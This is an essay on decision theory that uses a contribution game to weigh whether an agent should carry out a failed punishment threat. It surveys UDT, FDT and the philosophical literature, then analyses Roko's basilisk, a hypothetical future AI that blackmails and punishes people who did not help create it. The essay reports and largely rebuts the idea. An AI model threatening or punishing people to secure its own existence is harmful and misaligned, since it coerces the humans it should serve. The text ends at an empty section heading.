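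For this reason, it matters whether B always reasoned this way or started later. Suppose B follows CDT when A examines its design. A correctly expects no punishment and refuses. Years later, B's engineers replace its decision procedure with UDT. A's forecast was about the old procedure, so the new one's output does not affect it. The chance that A contributes is the same whether or not the new B punishes (*r* = *s*), and punishing would only make B lose 5. If the new B follows UDT consistently, it will therefore leave A alone.

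Soares and Fallenstein accept a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. They think that a programmer writing an agent that will face its own copy should make it cooperate, but that a programmer who can alter one of the two agents after the copying should make that one defect, because the change won't carry over to the other.

The result is different if A could have foreseen B's conversion, perhaps because B's original design would lead it to consider the arguments for UDT and accept them. B's punishment would then follow from a way of reasoning that was already in its design when A examined it. A would have to estimate the chance that B converts and the chance that it punishes after converting. If these are 40 and 80 percent, the overall chance of punishment is 32 percent, just below the one third at which A should contribute. If they are 50 and 80 percent, the overall chance is 40 percent,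 and A should contribute.

A's forecast also depends on how much B changes when it rewrites itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist over time and sketches results for several versions of UDT. If B's way of deciding persists, A can learn about a much later version of B from an early design.

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) asks why someone who doesn't already follow UDT would start acting as though they did. Their reason determines which earlier predictions their new policy covers. For example, someone might commit to paying Omega because they expect to face counterfactual mugging in the future. That expectation gives them no reason to pay an Omega who approached them before they committed.

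Omega may make its prediction before someone makes the commitment but approach them afterwards. If that person previously followed CDT, they refuse to pay, because the commitment couldn't have caused the prediction. If they previously followed EDT, they may pay, because making the commitment was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

Other reasons can apply even to an agent that has been in the problem from the start. B might care about what happens in a possible world where A contributed, for example because it thinks that world exists too. Or B might suspect that it is a simulation A is running to make a prediction. Stastny points out that the simulated agent need not share the real one's goals. To predict what an agent that wants paperclips would do, Omega could simulate one that reasons the same way but wants staples. The simulated agent would have no reason to help the real one get paperclips.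 So even if B thinks it is probably a simulation, it may have no causal reason to punish.

### When B's existence is evidence

The starting beliefs B uses to judge its policies matter especially when B exists only because the project succeeded. If too few landowners had paid for the bridge, there would be no bridge, and B would not exist to run it. B can therefore infer from its own existence that enough of them contributed.

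Suppose the bridge is worth 50 to B, and landowners who can predict B's policy are more likely to pay for it if B is a punisher. Two of them still refuse, and punishing both lowers B's payoff by 10.

| | B punishes refusals | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bridge comes to exist | 60% | 40% |
| B's payoff if it does | 40 | 50 |
| Average, counting no bridge as 0 | 24 | 20 |

Under pure UDT, B does not update even on its own existence. Punishing is then the better policy by 4, because B has to punish only in cases where the bridge exists, and the policy makes those cases more common. If B does treat its own existence as known, it compares 40 with 50 and leaves the refusers alone. It might still have reason to punish if the threat also led to a larger bridge, but not to ensure that there is a bridge.

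The calculation also depends on how bad B considers never having existed. If B wants people to be able to cross the river, a world with no bridge is clearly worse. But if B regards never having existed as just as good as running the bridge without punishing anyone, the missing bridge also counts as 50. A policy of punishing is then worth 44 on average, compared with 50 for not punishing, so B would not punish even if it ignored the fact that it exists.

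*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 LessWrong post, applies the same idea to the reader. Omega offers you two boxes containing $100 each, and you may take both or only Box B. It then tells you that a god called Prometheus made you. He looked through blueprints for possible people and created only those he guessed would take just Box B, and his guesses were usually right.

You get $100 more by taking both boxes if you treat your existence as known. Without that assumption, taking one box looks better, even if you value existing only for the money. If Prometheus guesses correctly 90 percent of the time, people disposed to take one box have a 90 percent chance of existing to collect $100, an average of $90. People disposed to take both have a 10 percent chance of existing to collect $200, an average of $20.

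The post then challenges readers to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to evolution. By that reasoning, you exist because your ancestors had children, so perhaps you should have as many as possible, even by immoral means. One reader replied that evolution doesn't predict what you will do or contain anything like your reasoning. Another argued that even if 95 percent of people chose as their parents did, you would already know that your parents had children, and your choice couldn't change that.

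Someone whose reply relies on already knowing that they exist should also take both of Omega's boxes, but someone whose reply relies on the fact that evolution didn't predict them can still take one box, because Prometheus did predict them.

The reply about prediction applies to many of the people who helped bring B into existence. A landowner who paid because he wanted to cross the river did not consider what B would do, so B's policy did not affect his choice, whether or not B counts its existence as known. The choice of starting beliefs matters only if some people contributed because they foresaw the policy.

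Dai lists a related problem among the open questions in UDT. The theory assumes that an agent's preferences are about how whole worlds turn out, but people also seem to have preferences about themselves, such as wanting a good life for the particular person they happen to be. Dai asks how UDT should handle such preferences, and where an agent's preferences about possible worlds come from if those preferences take the place of beliefs about its own existence. If B cares only about what it will experience from now on, it isn't obvious why it should care whether a different policy would have made its existence less likely.

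### A coin made of mathematics

B could also start out uncertain about facts that could never have been otherwise. Nesov raised this possibility in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) by replacing Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Even digits count as tails and odd digits as heads. The digit is 8, so Omega asks you for $100.

Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may think odd and even equally likely. For them, paying is as good a policy as it was with the coin. Before a coin toss, the result is still open, but the digit was always 8. The only earlier point at which paying looks good is before you've done the calculation.

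It is also hard to say what Omega is predicting. If it uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, it has to work out what you would have done if that digit had been even before it can decide whether to give you the money. Nesov imagines Omega replacing the calculation of the digit in your code with the opposite answer and then running the code. One reader objected that there is no objective answer to what you would do if mathematics were different, so the result depends on how Omega makes the replacement. With a coin, Omega only needs to run your code on the input "the coin landed tails".

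In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), you have just come into existence and want only paperclips. Omega says it found the millionth digit of pi to be odd, and therefore gave you a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, it would have given an agent that wants only staples a universe that can produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. You check the digit, and it is odd.

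An agent that wants staples then asks you to hand over your universe, because you would have agreed to the swap before you knew the digit. At even odds, the swap would have multiplied your expected number of paperclips by ten billion, but now it would leave you with none.

A follow-up post, *should logical probabilities be updateless too*, compares this to being asked to pay "because 2+2=4". One reader suggested there may be a limit to how simple the fact can be. Even a follower of CDT preparing for the future wouldn't commit to paying if 1 equals 1, because it would already know that 1 equals 1. So it isn't clear that a follower of UDT should pay either. Stastny similarly finds no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts that you already knew when you first considered becoming updateless.

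In the contribution game, the relevant calculation may be about A. Suppose B once expected A to respond to threats often enough to make punishing the better policy. B then works through A's reasoning and finds that A would have refused to contribute whether or not B would punish. B punishes if it judges its policy by what it expected before this calculation, but not if it judges by what it knows afterwards.

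B therefore has to decide which observations to set aside and how much to think before choosing a policy. It needs to think enough to estimate well how A responds, but if it thinks too much, it may discover that A holds out and so come second in a commitment race. Dai says it is still unclear how to make an agent updateless about mathematics. *Doubts about Updatelessness* cites the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging as a reason to doubt that full updatelessness can be achieved.

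### Situations nobody foresaw

UDT also has trouble when an agent's earlier self could not have thought of the situation it now faces. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) first describes a case without this problem. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

If Alice has a low card, she can avoid a loss by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob puts the probability that it is high at one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. A follower of UDT therefore keeps even a low card hidden, as it would have committed to doing before the draw.

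Alice can work out this policy because there are only two possible cards. Demski and Garrabrant argue that real agents can't list every possible situation, because they are smaller than the world they live in. Such agents sometimes have to think of new possibilities, and their earlier selves don't know enough to make all their decisions.

Suppose B had never considered that people might have refused to pay for the bridge before B existed. B then has no starting beliefs about how they would have responded to its policy. It could ask what it would have believed if it had considered the question, but it would also have to decide what else it would have known, including whether the bridge would ever exist.

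A has similar difficulty predicting B. In the example where punishing raises the chance of a bridge from 40 to 60 percent, B punishes if it ignores its own existence but not if it takes its existence as known. Even a landowner who understood everything else about B would have to guess which it would do. With the usual payoffs, and leaving aside any benefit from the bridge itself, he should contribute only if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will ignore its own existence.

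## Whether to punish after the threat has failed

Suppose B's starting beliefs were reasonable and punishing was clearly the better policy. If A reads B correctly 90 percent of the time, for example, the policy is worth 44.5 to B on average, compared with 5 for doing nothing. But one A in ten misreads B and refuses to contribute. B must then decide whether to give up 5 to punish A, when doing so can no longer gain B anything. A follower of UDT would punish, but a follower of CDT or EDT wouldn't.

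Philosophers were arguing about decisions like this three decades before Dai described UDT, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons.

### Intending to do what you would have reason not to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies, so it must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

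Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to. But an intention to retaliate also influences the enemy, and if it deters the attack, the retaliation never happens.

Kavka also argues that a fully rational and moral person could not form this intention. Such a person could vow to retaliate, but the vow would not be a rational intention, because they would know they'd have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. To form the intention, they would first have to make themselves less rational or less good. Kavka expects few real cases to be quite like this, since bluffing usually has some chance of working.

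In 1983 Kavka turned the problem into a puzzle without weapons or enemies. A billionaire will give you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money in the morning, and you may then change your mind about drinking. Once you have the money, drinking the toxin can only make you ill. Kavka thought a rational person would foresee this, and so could not form the intention or get the money.

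B has the same difficulty if A can tell what B sincerely intends. B would like to intend to punish, but if it follows CDT, it knows it will have no reason to punish once A has refused. A follower of UDT can form the intention easily, because it expects to still favour punishing after a refusal.

### From a rational plan to a rational act

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is also rational to retaliate. He thought nobody could consistently accept the policy and reject the acts it requires.

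*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) develops this idea with an example about two farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's a week later, and you would both do better by harvesting together. Your neighbour will help you only if you sincerely assure him that you'll return the help, and he can tell when you are lying. But you are about to sell your farm and move to Florida, so you will gain nothing by returning the help.

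Gauthier thinks you should return the help anyway, because giving the assurance and honouring it is the best whole course of action open to you. You would do even better to accept the help and then leave, but you can't plan to do this, since you can't sincerely assure someone that you'll do what you plan not to do.

By 1994, Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. As MacIntosh explains in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier's 1984 theory supports carrying out both assurances and threats, but his 1994 theory supports carrying out only assurances. Comparing how each plan turns out shows why.

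| Who made the plan | Without the plan | Plan carried out | Plan dropped at the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer | Harvests alone | Gets help and returns it | Gets help and gives none |
| The person offered the toxin | Gets nothing | Gets $1 million and is ill for a day | Gets $1 million |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Probably dies | Lives and pays $1,000 | Lives and pays nothing |
| B, when A has refused | 0 | −5 | 0 |

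The farmer, the hitchhiker and the person who drinks the toxin are all better off than if they had never made the plan, whereas B is worse off, because it has to carry out its plan only when the plan has failed. So someone can consistently believe that the hitchhiker should pay and that B should not punish. TDT may also recommend paying but not punishing, though for a different reason.

An agent that follows UDT rejects this distinction because it judges a plan by its average result, not by how the plan turned out this time. That average already includes B's occasional loss of 5.

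### A useful disposition and an irrational act

Others deny that a good plan can justify a bad act. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfil it. Forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second, though Lewis finds it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one.

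Lewis considers an objection to this view. To give yourself an intention, you may have to give yourself a desire to act on it, which you would then satisfy by acting. He replies that if the desire conflicts with everything else you want, satisfying it is rational only in a minimal sense. Similarly, if B made itself want to hurt A, punishing A would satisfy that want without serving B's aims as a whole.

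*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) supports this view with a case adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and the robber, who saw you take it, realises that threats no longer work on you. Taking the drug was rational, but while the insanity lasts, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. If every act that comes from a useful disposition is rational, burning the manuscripts is rational too, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

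Parfit describes several versions of Gauthier's rule, which have different consequences for B:

- If you should act on any disposition that you had good reason to acquire, B should punish.
- If you should act on a disposition only while you have reason to think that acquiring it has made your life go better, the answer depends on B's past. A B that has already collected 50 from another landowner should punish, but a B that has only ever dealt with A should not.
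- If you should act on a disposition only while having it is good for you, B should not punish, provided that nobody else will be influenced.

Parfit doubts that past benefits can matter in this way. If a disposition to ignore threats once saved your life but is now about to get you killed, there seems little point in keeping it. However, a rule based only on present benefits would not support keeping promises either. The hitchhiker, for example, benefits from being trustworthy while stranded in the desert, but no longer benefits once at the cash machine.

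Parfit also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier originally assumed the standard view that an act is rational if it is best for you, and argued that it would be best for you to believe his theory instead. But the two conflict, so if the standard view is true, Gauthier's theory is false, and if the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it implies you should believe.

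Kagan's objection also weakens one argument for UDT. A follower of CDT may have good reason to become something close to a follower of UDT before A forms a belief about it. This shows that the change is useful, but not that UDT is right about what to do once A has refused.

### Threats that carry themselves out

Nobody would face this decision if the punishment were automatic. In *The Doomsday Machine*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander imagines a satellite that detects every deliberate crime and destroys the criminal with a ray, even if the crime is overstaying at a parking meter. Everyone has been told about it, and nobody can stop it once someone has committed a crime.

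Most people would probably call this excessive punishment. Alexander compares it to a castle moat, which the owner has no duty to drain even if a thief who can't swim announces that he is going to cross it. Alexander sees no relevant difference between the moat, the satellite, and a diamond fitted with a bomb that would destroy both the thief and the diamond. B's punishment resembles the bomb, since it harms both sides and doesn't recover what B wanted.

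Alexander's two conditions are that the target had no right to do what triggers the harm and had adequate warning. B's threat fails the first condition if A never owed the money, and the second if A had no way to know about the threat. Some philosophers think that meeting both conditions isn't enough. Alexander quotes Alan Goldman, who points out that you can't justify assaulting someone by having warned them that you would if they said anything you believed to be false.

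Alexander is also less certain about punishments that a person has to carry out. Suppose the owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking the thief in the moat, and could call them off with a whistle. Alexander doesn't settle whether the owner must do so. If the owner must, he writes, we may have a reason to leave such punishments to machines.

Finkelstein (1999) argues in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that inflicting a harm may sometimes become permissible because the threat of it has failed to prevent wrongdoing. Even if this is right, B would only be permitted to punish, and B would still need a reason to give up 5.

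### A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times

UDT and FDT offer such a reason, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is a bad one. In an example from his *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this situation again. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

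One reader replied that a follower of FDT would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes, as with mechanical blackmail. Schwarz answered that his objection needs only a sufficiently reliable blackmailer, whom FDT still recommends refusing to pay.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case called Bomb in which following the policy would kill you. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a live bomb in Left, and if you take that box, you will burn to death. Right is empty, but you have to pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left because she forecast that you would take Right. If she had forecast that you would take Left, she would have put nothing in either box. Her forecasts were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from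 your choice.

FDT recommends taking Left, even though you can see the bomb and know that taking Left will kill you. People with a policy of taking Right almost always lose $100, while those with a policy of taking Left almost always lose nothing and have a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Most of us take far greater risks to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop.

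MacAskill's objection rests on Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that you should take the best option when you are certain what each one would get you. After A refuses, B is certain that punishing would get it −5 and doing nothing would get it 0, so by this principle B should do nothing.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares someone who sees the bomb to a gambler who knows they have lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. The bet was still a good one. Demski adds that the disagreement is familiar from game theory. FDT picks the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT, like Selten's test, requires the choice to be best from the present point onward.

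The gambling comparison is incomplete because a gambler who has lost usually can't get the stake back, while the person facing the bomb can still avoid dying by paying $100, and B can still avoid losing 5. The comparison shows that the policy was a good bet, but MacAskill could accept that without agreeing that anyone should take Left.

MacAskill also objected to judging choices by the beliefs you started with. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and preferred hummus, surely you shouldn't order avocado. Demski agrees, because the best policy from the start was to order whichever you turned out to like. Here, as with Dai's urn, following the best policy gives the same result as updating. They give different results in cases like Bomb, where someone else has already responded to a forecast of your choice.

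*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, another defense of FDT, argues that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. Without this shared dependence, FDT would give no reason to take Left.

In the same discussion, another reader defended a version of MacAskill's argument. Suppose the predictor simulated you looking at a bomb, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, you'll cease to exist as soon as you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you if you care only about yourself. If you are the real person, taking Left kills you. So a selfish person should take Right.

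UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it allows only preferences about whole worlds. Someone else pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit, before looking, to taking Left. But both agreed that a selfish person who hadn't committed would be rational to take Right. B may avoid this problem if it cares about the bridge and not about itself.

The contribution game is a much milder case than Bomb, since B loses only 5 by punishing. People who would never take Left in Bomb might not mind B punishing A. But the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs rules out punishing A as well as taking Left, however little B would lose.

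### What a refusal tells B about A

A follower of TDT may learn from a refusal that it was wrong about A. In the 2009 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky was unsure whether even a follower of UDT would handle this correctly. If B is certain that A predicts perfectly and gives in to punishers, a refusal means that B is either wrong about A or not the punisher it thinks it is.

Another participant replied that a good decision procedure should never be mistaken, only uncertain. B should have considered from the start that A might not respond to the threat. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A is a perfect reader who gives in to punishers, and a 20 percent chance that A always refuses. Punishing is then worth 39 to B on average (80 percent of 50, minus 20 percent of 5), and doing nothing is worth 0.

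If A refuses even though B's policy is to punish, B can be sure that A is the type who always refuses. If B updates on this, it sees that its policy could never have worked on this A. If B follows UDT, it still punishes, because it already allowed for a 20 percent chance of such an A when it chose the policy.

So A's refusal need not be a paradox for B, but B's response depends on how much doubt it started with. If B had thought there was only a 5 percent chance that A was a reader, punishing would have been worth −2.25, and B would never have adopted the policy. If B had started with no doubt, it could not use its starting beliefs to decide what to do. A policy of punishing would seem to have no downside, because B would have been certain that it would never have to carry it out.

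Defenders of FDT have used a similar argument against Schwarz. If a blackmailer never errs and never targets people who refuse, nobody who refuses can face the demand. One reader concluded that critics were judging FDT by situations that can't happen. Schwarz replied that the predictor can make mistakes in all his examples. In those cases, some people who refuse are blackmailed, and some landowners refuse a B that punishes.

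### Loyalty to an earlier commitment

The philosopher Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory comes close to UDT in practice. Under it, you should act as you would have committed yourself to act, whether or not you ever had the chance to do so. Before A chose, B would have committed itself to punishing, so B should punish.

A 2026 proposal keeps this advice but drops the claim that punishing is rational. It leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and treats UDT and FDT as accounts of how agents should bind their future selves, even to irrational acts. The proposal recommends making one general commitment now, to always do what it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment and then sees the bomb takes Left out of loyalty to their past self, fully aware of how unlucky they have been.

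Lewis and Parfit could accept much of this view, since they think it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. The view also plausibly explains why someone might keep a commitment after it has stopped being useful, as people sometimes do with promises.

But B must actually have made a commitment, and the commitment must hold. If B never made one, it can't be acting out of loyalty to its past self. If B made one only after A had formed a belief about B, CDT gives no reason for the commitment to cover A. Meacham's rule avoids both problems because it doesn't require B to have committed to anything. It therefore needs a different argument for why B should act as if it had, and critics of UDT see no such argument.

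### How to score a decision theory

Both sides can show that their agents do better, because they count different cases. Among Bs that have already been refused, those that do nothing always do better than punishers by 5. Across the whole game, including the cases in which A contributes, punishers do better as long as A reads them well enough.

Schwarz suggests judging a decision theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. This test favours doing nothing once the threat has failed. He agrees that selfish followers of FDT may do better over a lifetime than selfish followers of CDT, because people blackmail them less, but he doesn't think this shows that their choices are right. Any such advantage also depends on their surroundings. If someone gave followers of FDT worse options than everyone else, following FDT would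 be a disadvantage.

One of Schwarz's readers would instead treat thought experiments like tests of a computer program. A theory takes a problem description and returns a strategy, which earns a score. The theory passes if no other strategy would have scored higher, and the reader thinks that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and by his standard FDT fails every test he described.

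Schwarz also thinks a simpler way to build an agent that resists blackmail is to give a follower of CDT some pride or a vengeful streak. B could likewise be built to punish out of anger, as the students in the experiments probably did. Schwarz's reader objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for achieving them. An engineer who wanted B to care only about the bridge would indeed have to make it care about something else too if they built it this way.

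The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining what this means. For policy-makers, such as legislators deciding what kind of reasoning to promote through education, he proposes measuring a theory by the average result if everyone in a population were made to follow it.

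Sjölander applies this measure to Newcomb's problem. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast "both boxes" if people are made to follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT does better if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.1 percentage points for prizes of $1,000 and $1 million. So CDT does better if the predictor relies on age and education, which a change of theory wouldn't affect, but EDT does better if the predictor can detect even slightly how people reason.

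Sjölander also proposes a theory that tells each person to maximise their own expected result instead of the population's average. He proves that it is the best theory by his measure if people's beliefs are correct and their theory affects their results only through what they do. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. The contribution game breaks it too if A can tell how B reasons.

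A similar measure could favour punishment even when no individual B has reason to punish. If landowners know only how many bridge owners punish, a legislator could get every owner 50 instead of 0 by making them all punish. Any one owner could still secretly stop punishing without losing a contribution.

Sjölander's model assumes that people act independently, so it doesn't cover owners whose results depend on one another's reputation. Unlike the legislator, who chooses for all the owners at once, B chooses only for itself, unless the other owners reason so much like B that they will all decide the same way.

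## The 2010 argument that a future AI would punish those who did not help build it

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a version of this problem in which B is a future AI and A is anyone alive today. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the main passage. Roko thought that a superintelligent AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but hadn't given all their disposable income to the cause. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.)

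This argument has frightened some people, but it gives nobody alive today a reason for fear. Nobody can predict such an AI well enough for its real policy to affect what they do.

### What Roko concluded

Roko was writing about a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals humans might develop with further moral progress. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible because of the good it could do. One reader later estimated that each day sooner it arrived would save about 150,000 lives. The AI might therefore threaten people to make them donate more. It would concentrate on people who had thought about the argument, since they were most likely to work out how it would behave. Roko called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

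Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) quotes an exchange from the original discussion. A reader objected that threats would bring the developers a mob with pitchforks, not more donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side, and that the developers should choose a goal for the AI that ruled out such threats.

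Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. The argument became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it supposedly put people at risk. Most LessWrong users who commented had rejected it, but the ban kept them from explaining why. Outside sites reported that LessWrong users believed the argument, or that someone had used it to raise money for the AI, though Bensinger found that none of these sites cited an example. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right and had deleted the post in case some variant worked. The ban had ended by 2015.

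### The argument step by step

LessWrong's article reconstructs Roko's reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob, who know each other's source code. Alice lives before Bob exists, but she can read in his code that he would do things she likes if she had left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hadn't. If she is certain that he will exist one day, she has reason to leave him the money.

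If Bob followed CDT, Alice would see from his code that he would never punish her, and she would keep her money. If he follows TDT or UDT, he can take into account that Alice is in effect running a copy of his program in her head. (The article treats the two theories alike, although Yudkowsky had doubted in 2009 that a follower of TDT would punish after a refusal.)

In the contribution game, Alice would be an A who reads B perfectly and gives in to punishers. Bob gets 50 and never has to punish her. To apply this to living people and a future AI, Roko needs several further premises:

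1. Someone will build a superintelligent AI that would have wanted people to contribute to its creation.
2. The AI will choose by policy, as UDT recommends, so it can have reason to punish people after they have refused.
3. It will be willing to hurt those people and able to reach them.
4. People alive now can predict its policy well enough that their choices depend on it.
5. When they foresee punishment, they will contribute.
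6. The extra contributions will be worth more to the AI than it loses by punishing.

### Whether the AI would be willing to punish

Nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligent AI would follow. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an April 2026 LessWrong post defending a version of the argument, reports an objection from a user called tailcalled. The objection is that an AI that started with CDT might turn itself into the "Son of CDT" described earlier, but it would still have no reason to punish people for choices they made before it existed.

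The post's author replied that an AI might learn TDT before it became superintelligent, and might care about how many possible worlds it exists in. But as tailcalled pointed out, learning about a decision theory doesn't make an agent follow it. A person can understand UDT and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Roko's premise requires an AI that was updateless from the start, or whose early design would predictably make it so. If the threat is meant to bring the AI into existence, not just speed up its arrival, the AI must also set aside its knowledge that it exists.

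A benevolent AI would have a further reason not to punish. Suppose it counts A's gains and losses as its own. A contribution then raises its payoff by 40 instead of 50, because A loses 10, and a punishment lowers its payoff by 35 instead of 5, because A loses 30. Even if nobody would contribute without the threat, punishing would be the better policy only if the threat led at least 47 percent of people to contribute.

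Roko could reply that the AI would value a contribution at far more than 50 if it saved thousands of lives. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI acting on humanity's considered values would never punish people for not contributing, because most people's values are opposed to torture and blackmail. Such an AI would then refrain from threats however much it could gain by them.

Later versions of the argument mostly drop the assumption that the AI is benevolent. They also suppose that it could punish dead people by simulating copies of them. For this to work, enough information about a person would have to survive, and the person would have to care in advance about what happened to the copy. One critic of the 2026 post asked whether it could ever be rational to threaten a copy just because the original person had imagined that a copy might exist.

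These doubts about the AI are real, but none is decisive, because someone could in principle build an updateless AI with no concern for people. The argument would still require people to be able to predict what that AI would do.

### Whether anyone can read the AI's policy

The AI gains from a policy of punishing refusals only if *r*, the chance that someone contributes when the AI would punish refusal, is sufficiently higher than *s*, the chance that they contribute when it wouldn't. Suppose *r* is 30 percent and *s* is 29 percent. With the usual payoffs, the extra contributions are worth an average of 0.5 per person to the AI, but punishing the 70 percent who refuse lowers its payoff by 3.5, for a net loss of 3.

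| *r* | *s* | Gain from extra contributions | Loss from punishing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 3.5 | −3 .5 |
| 30% | 29% | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3 |
| 30% | 23% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 10 | 3.5 | +6.5 |

With *r* at 30 percent, the gap between *r* and *s* has to be more than 7 percentage points before punishing is worthwhile.

Fear of punishment can increase contributions without widening this gap. Someone who reads Roko's post, believes it and starts donating would have done the same if the AI were never going to punish anyone, so their contribution counts toward both *r* and *s*. If the post frightened everyone into contributing, both figures would be 100 percent, and the AI would still gain nothing by being a punisher.

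A gap would exist only if people's forecasts depended on the AI's real policy. Alice's forecast depends on Bob's policy because she reads his code. But nobody has the code of a superintelligent AI that doesn't exist yet. When people imagine what it would do, they rely on things like what they have read and how anxious they tend to be, which would be the same whatever the AI later decided.

Yudkowsky made this point in a 2014 reply that LessWrong's article quotes in full. As he understood it, nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon says he would want at least a planet-sized brain before simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. ("Acausal" dealings are between agents who can't communicate but reason about what the other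 would do.) A person who vaguely imagines a future AI is not simulating it in that much detail.

The same difficulty arises when the agents are in other possible worlds. In *Is acausal extortion possible*, an earlier LessWrong thread, one reader called the barriers to knowledge "severe", since we don't know that such worlds exist. Roko's AI would at least be in our own future, so we may learn something about what kind of AI people are likely to build. But even if we knew a good deal about that AI, we could still have no idea whether it would punish anyone for a choice made long before.

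### Why the AI would rather be believed than punish

In his 2014 reply, Yudkowsky also describes a problem that would remain even if people knew much more about the AI. A blackmailer does best when its target believes the threat and complies, and it never has to use resources to carry the threat out. If 30 percent of people contribute because they believe the threat, the AI gets an average of 15 per person if it doesn't punish the others and 11.5 if it does.

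Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player would like to cheat the other after leading them to expect cooperation. To cooperate with confidence, each needs strong evidence that the other won't do this. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might be able to get such evidence. But in Roko's case, the threatened person would have to do the work of making sure the threat was real, and Yudkowsky asks why anyone would go to that trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt them.

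People who make empty threats usually run some risk of being found out and punished, as the bluffers were in the experiment by Masclet and colleagues. An AI created after everyone has chosen runs no such risk, unless there are still others it wants to deter. By the time it leaves a refusal unpunished, contributors can't take their contributions back. It also doesn't have to make the threat itself, because people on the internet have already imagined it.

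A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI couldn't reason that punishing people makes them slightly more likely to cooperate, and that this is worth the resources. The answer depends on how much of the AI's resources punishment would use. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, it might be a tiny fraction. If punishing lowered its payoff by 0.005 instead of 5, then with *r* at 30 percent, a gap of 0.007 percentage points would be enough to justify it. The calculation with 30 and 29 percent would then favour punishing.

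Yudkowsky's side therefore needs the gap to be so close to zero that even a punishment using very few resources would be a waste. In a recent LessWrong discussion, one participant recalled that someone had asked Nate Soares whether an AI could get the relevant probability below something like one in 10²⁴, and that Soares had answered, "Flatly: yes." Nobody can verify a figure like that, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The gap comes only from people whose forecasts respond to the AI's actual decision, and as far as anyone knows, there are no such people. If there are none, the gap is zero, and any punishment would waste resources.

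Yudkowsky says there are other obstacles, which he hasn't described in case his reasoning has a flaw that someone could exploit. We can't give weight to unpublished arguments, but the two he published are enough for the case of a living person and a future AI.

### Refusing and opposing

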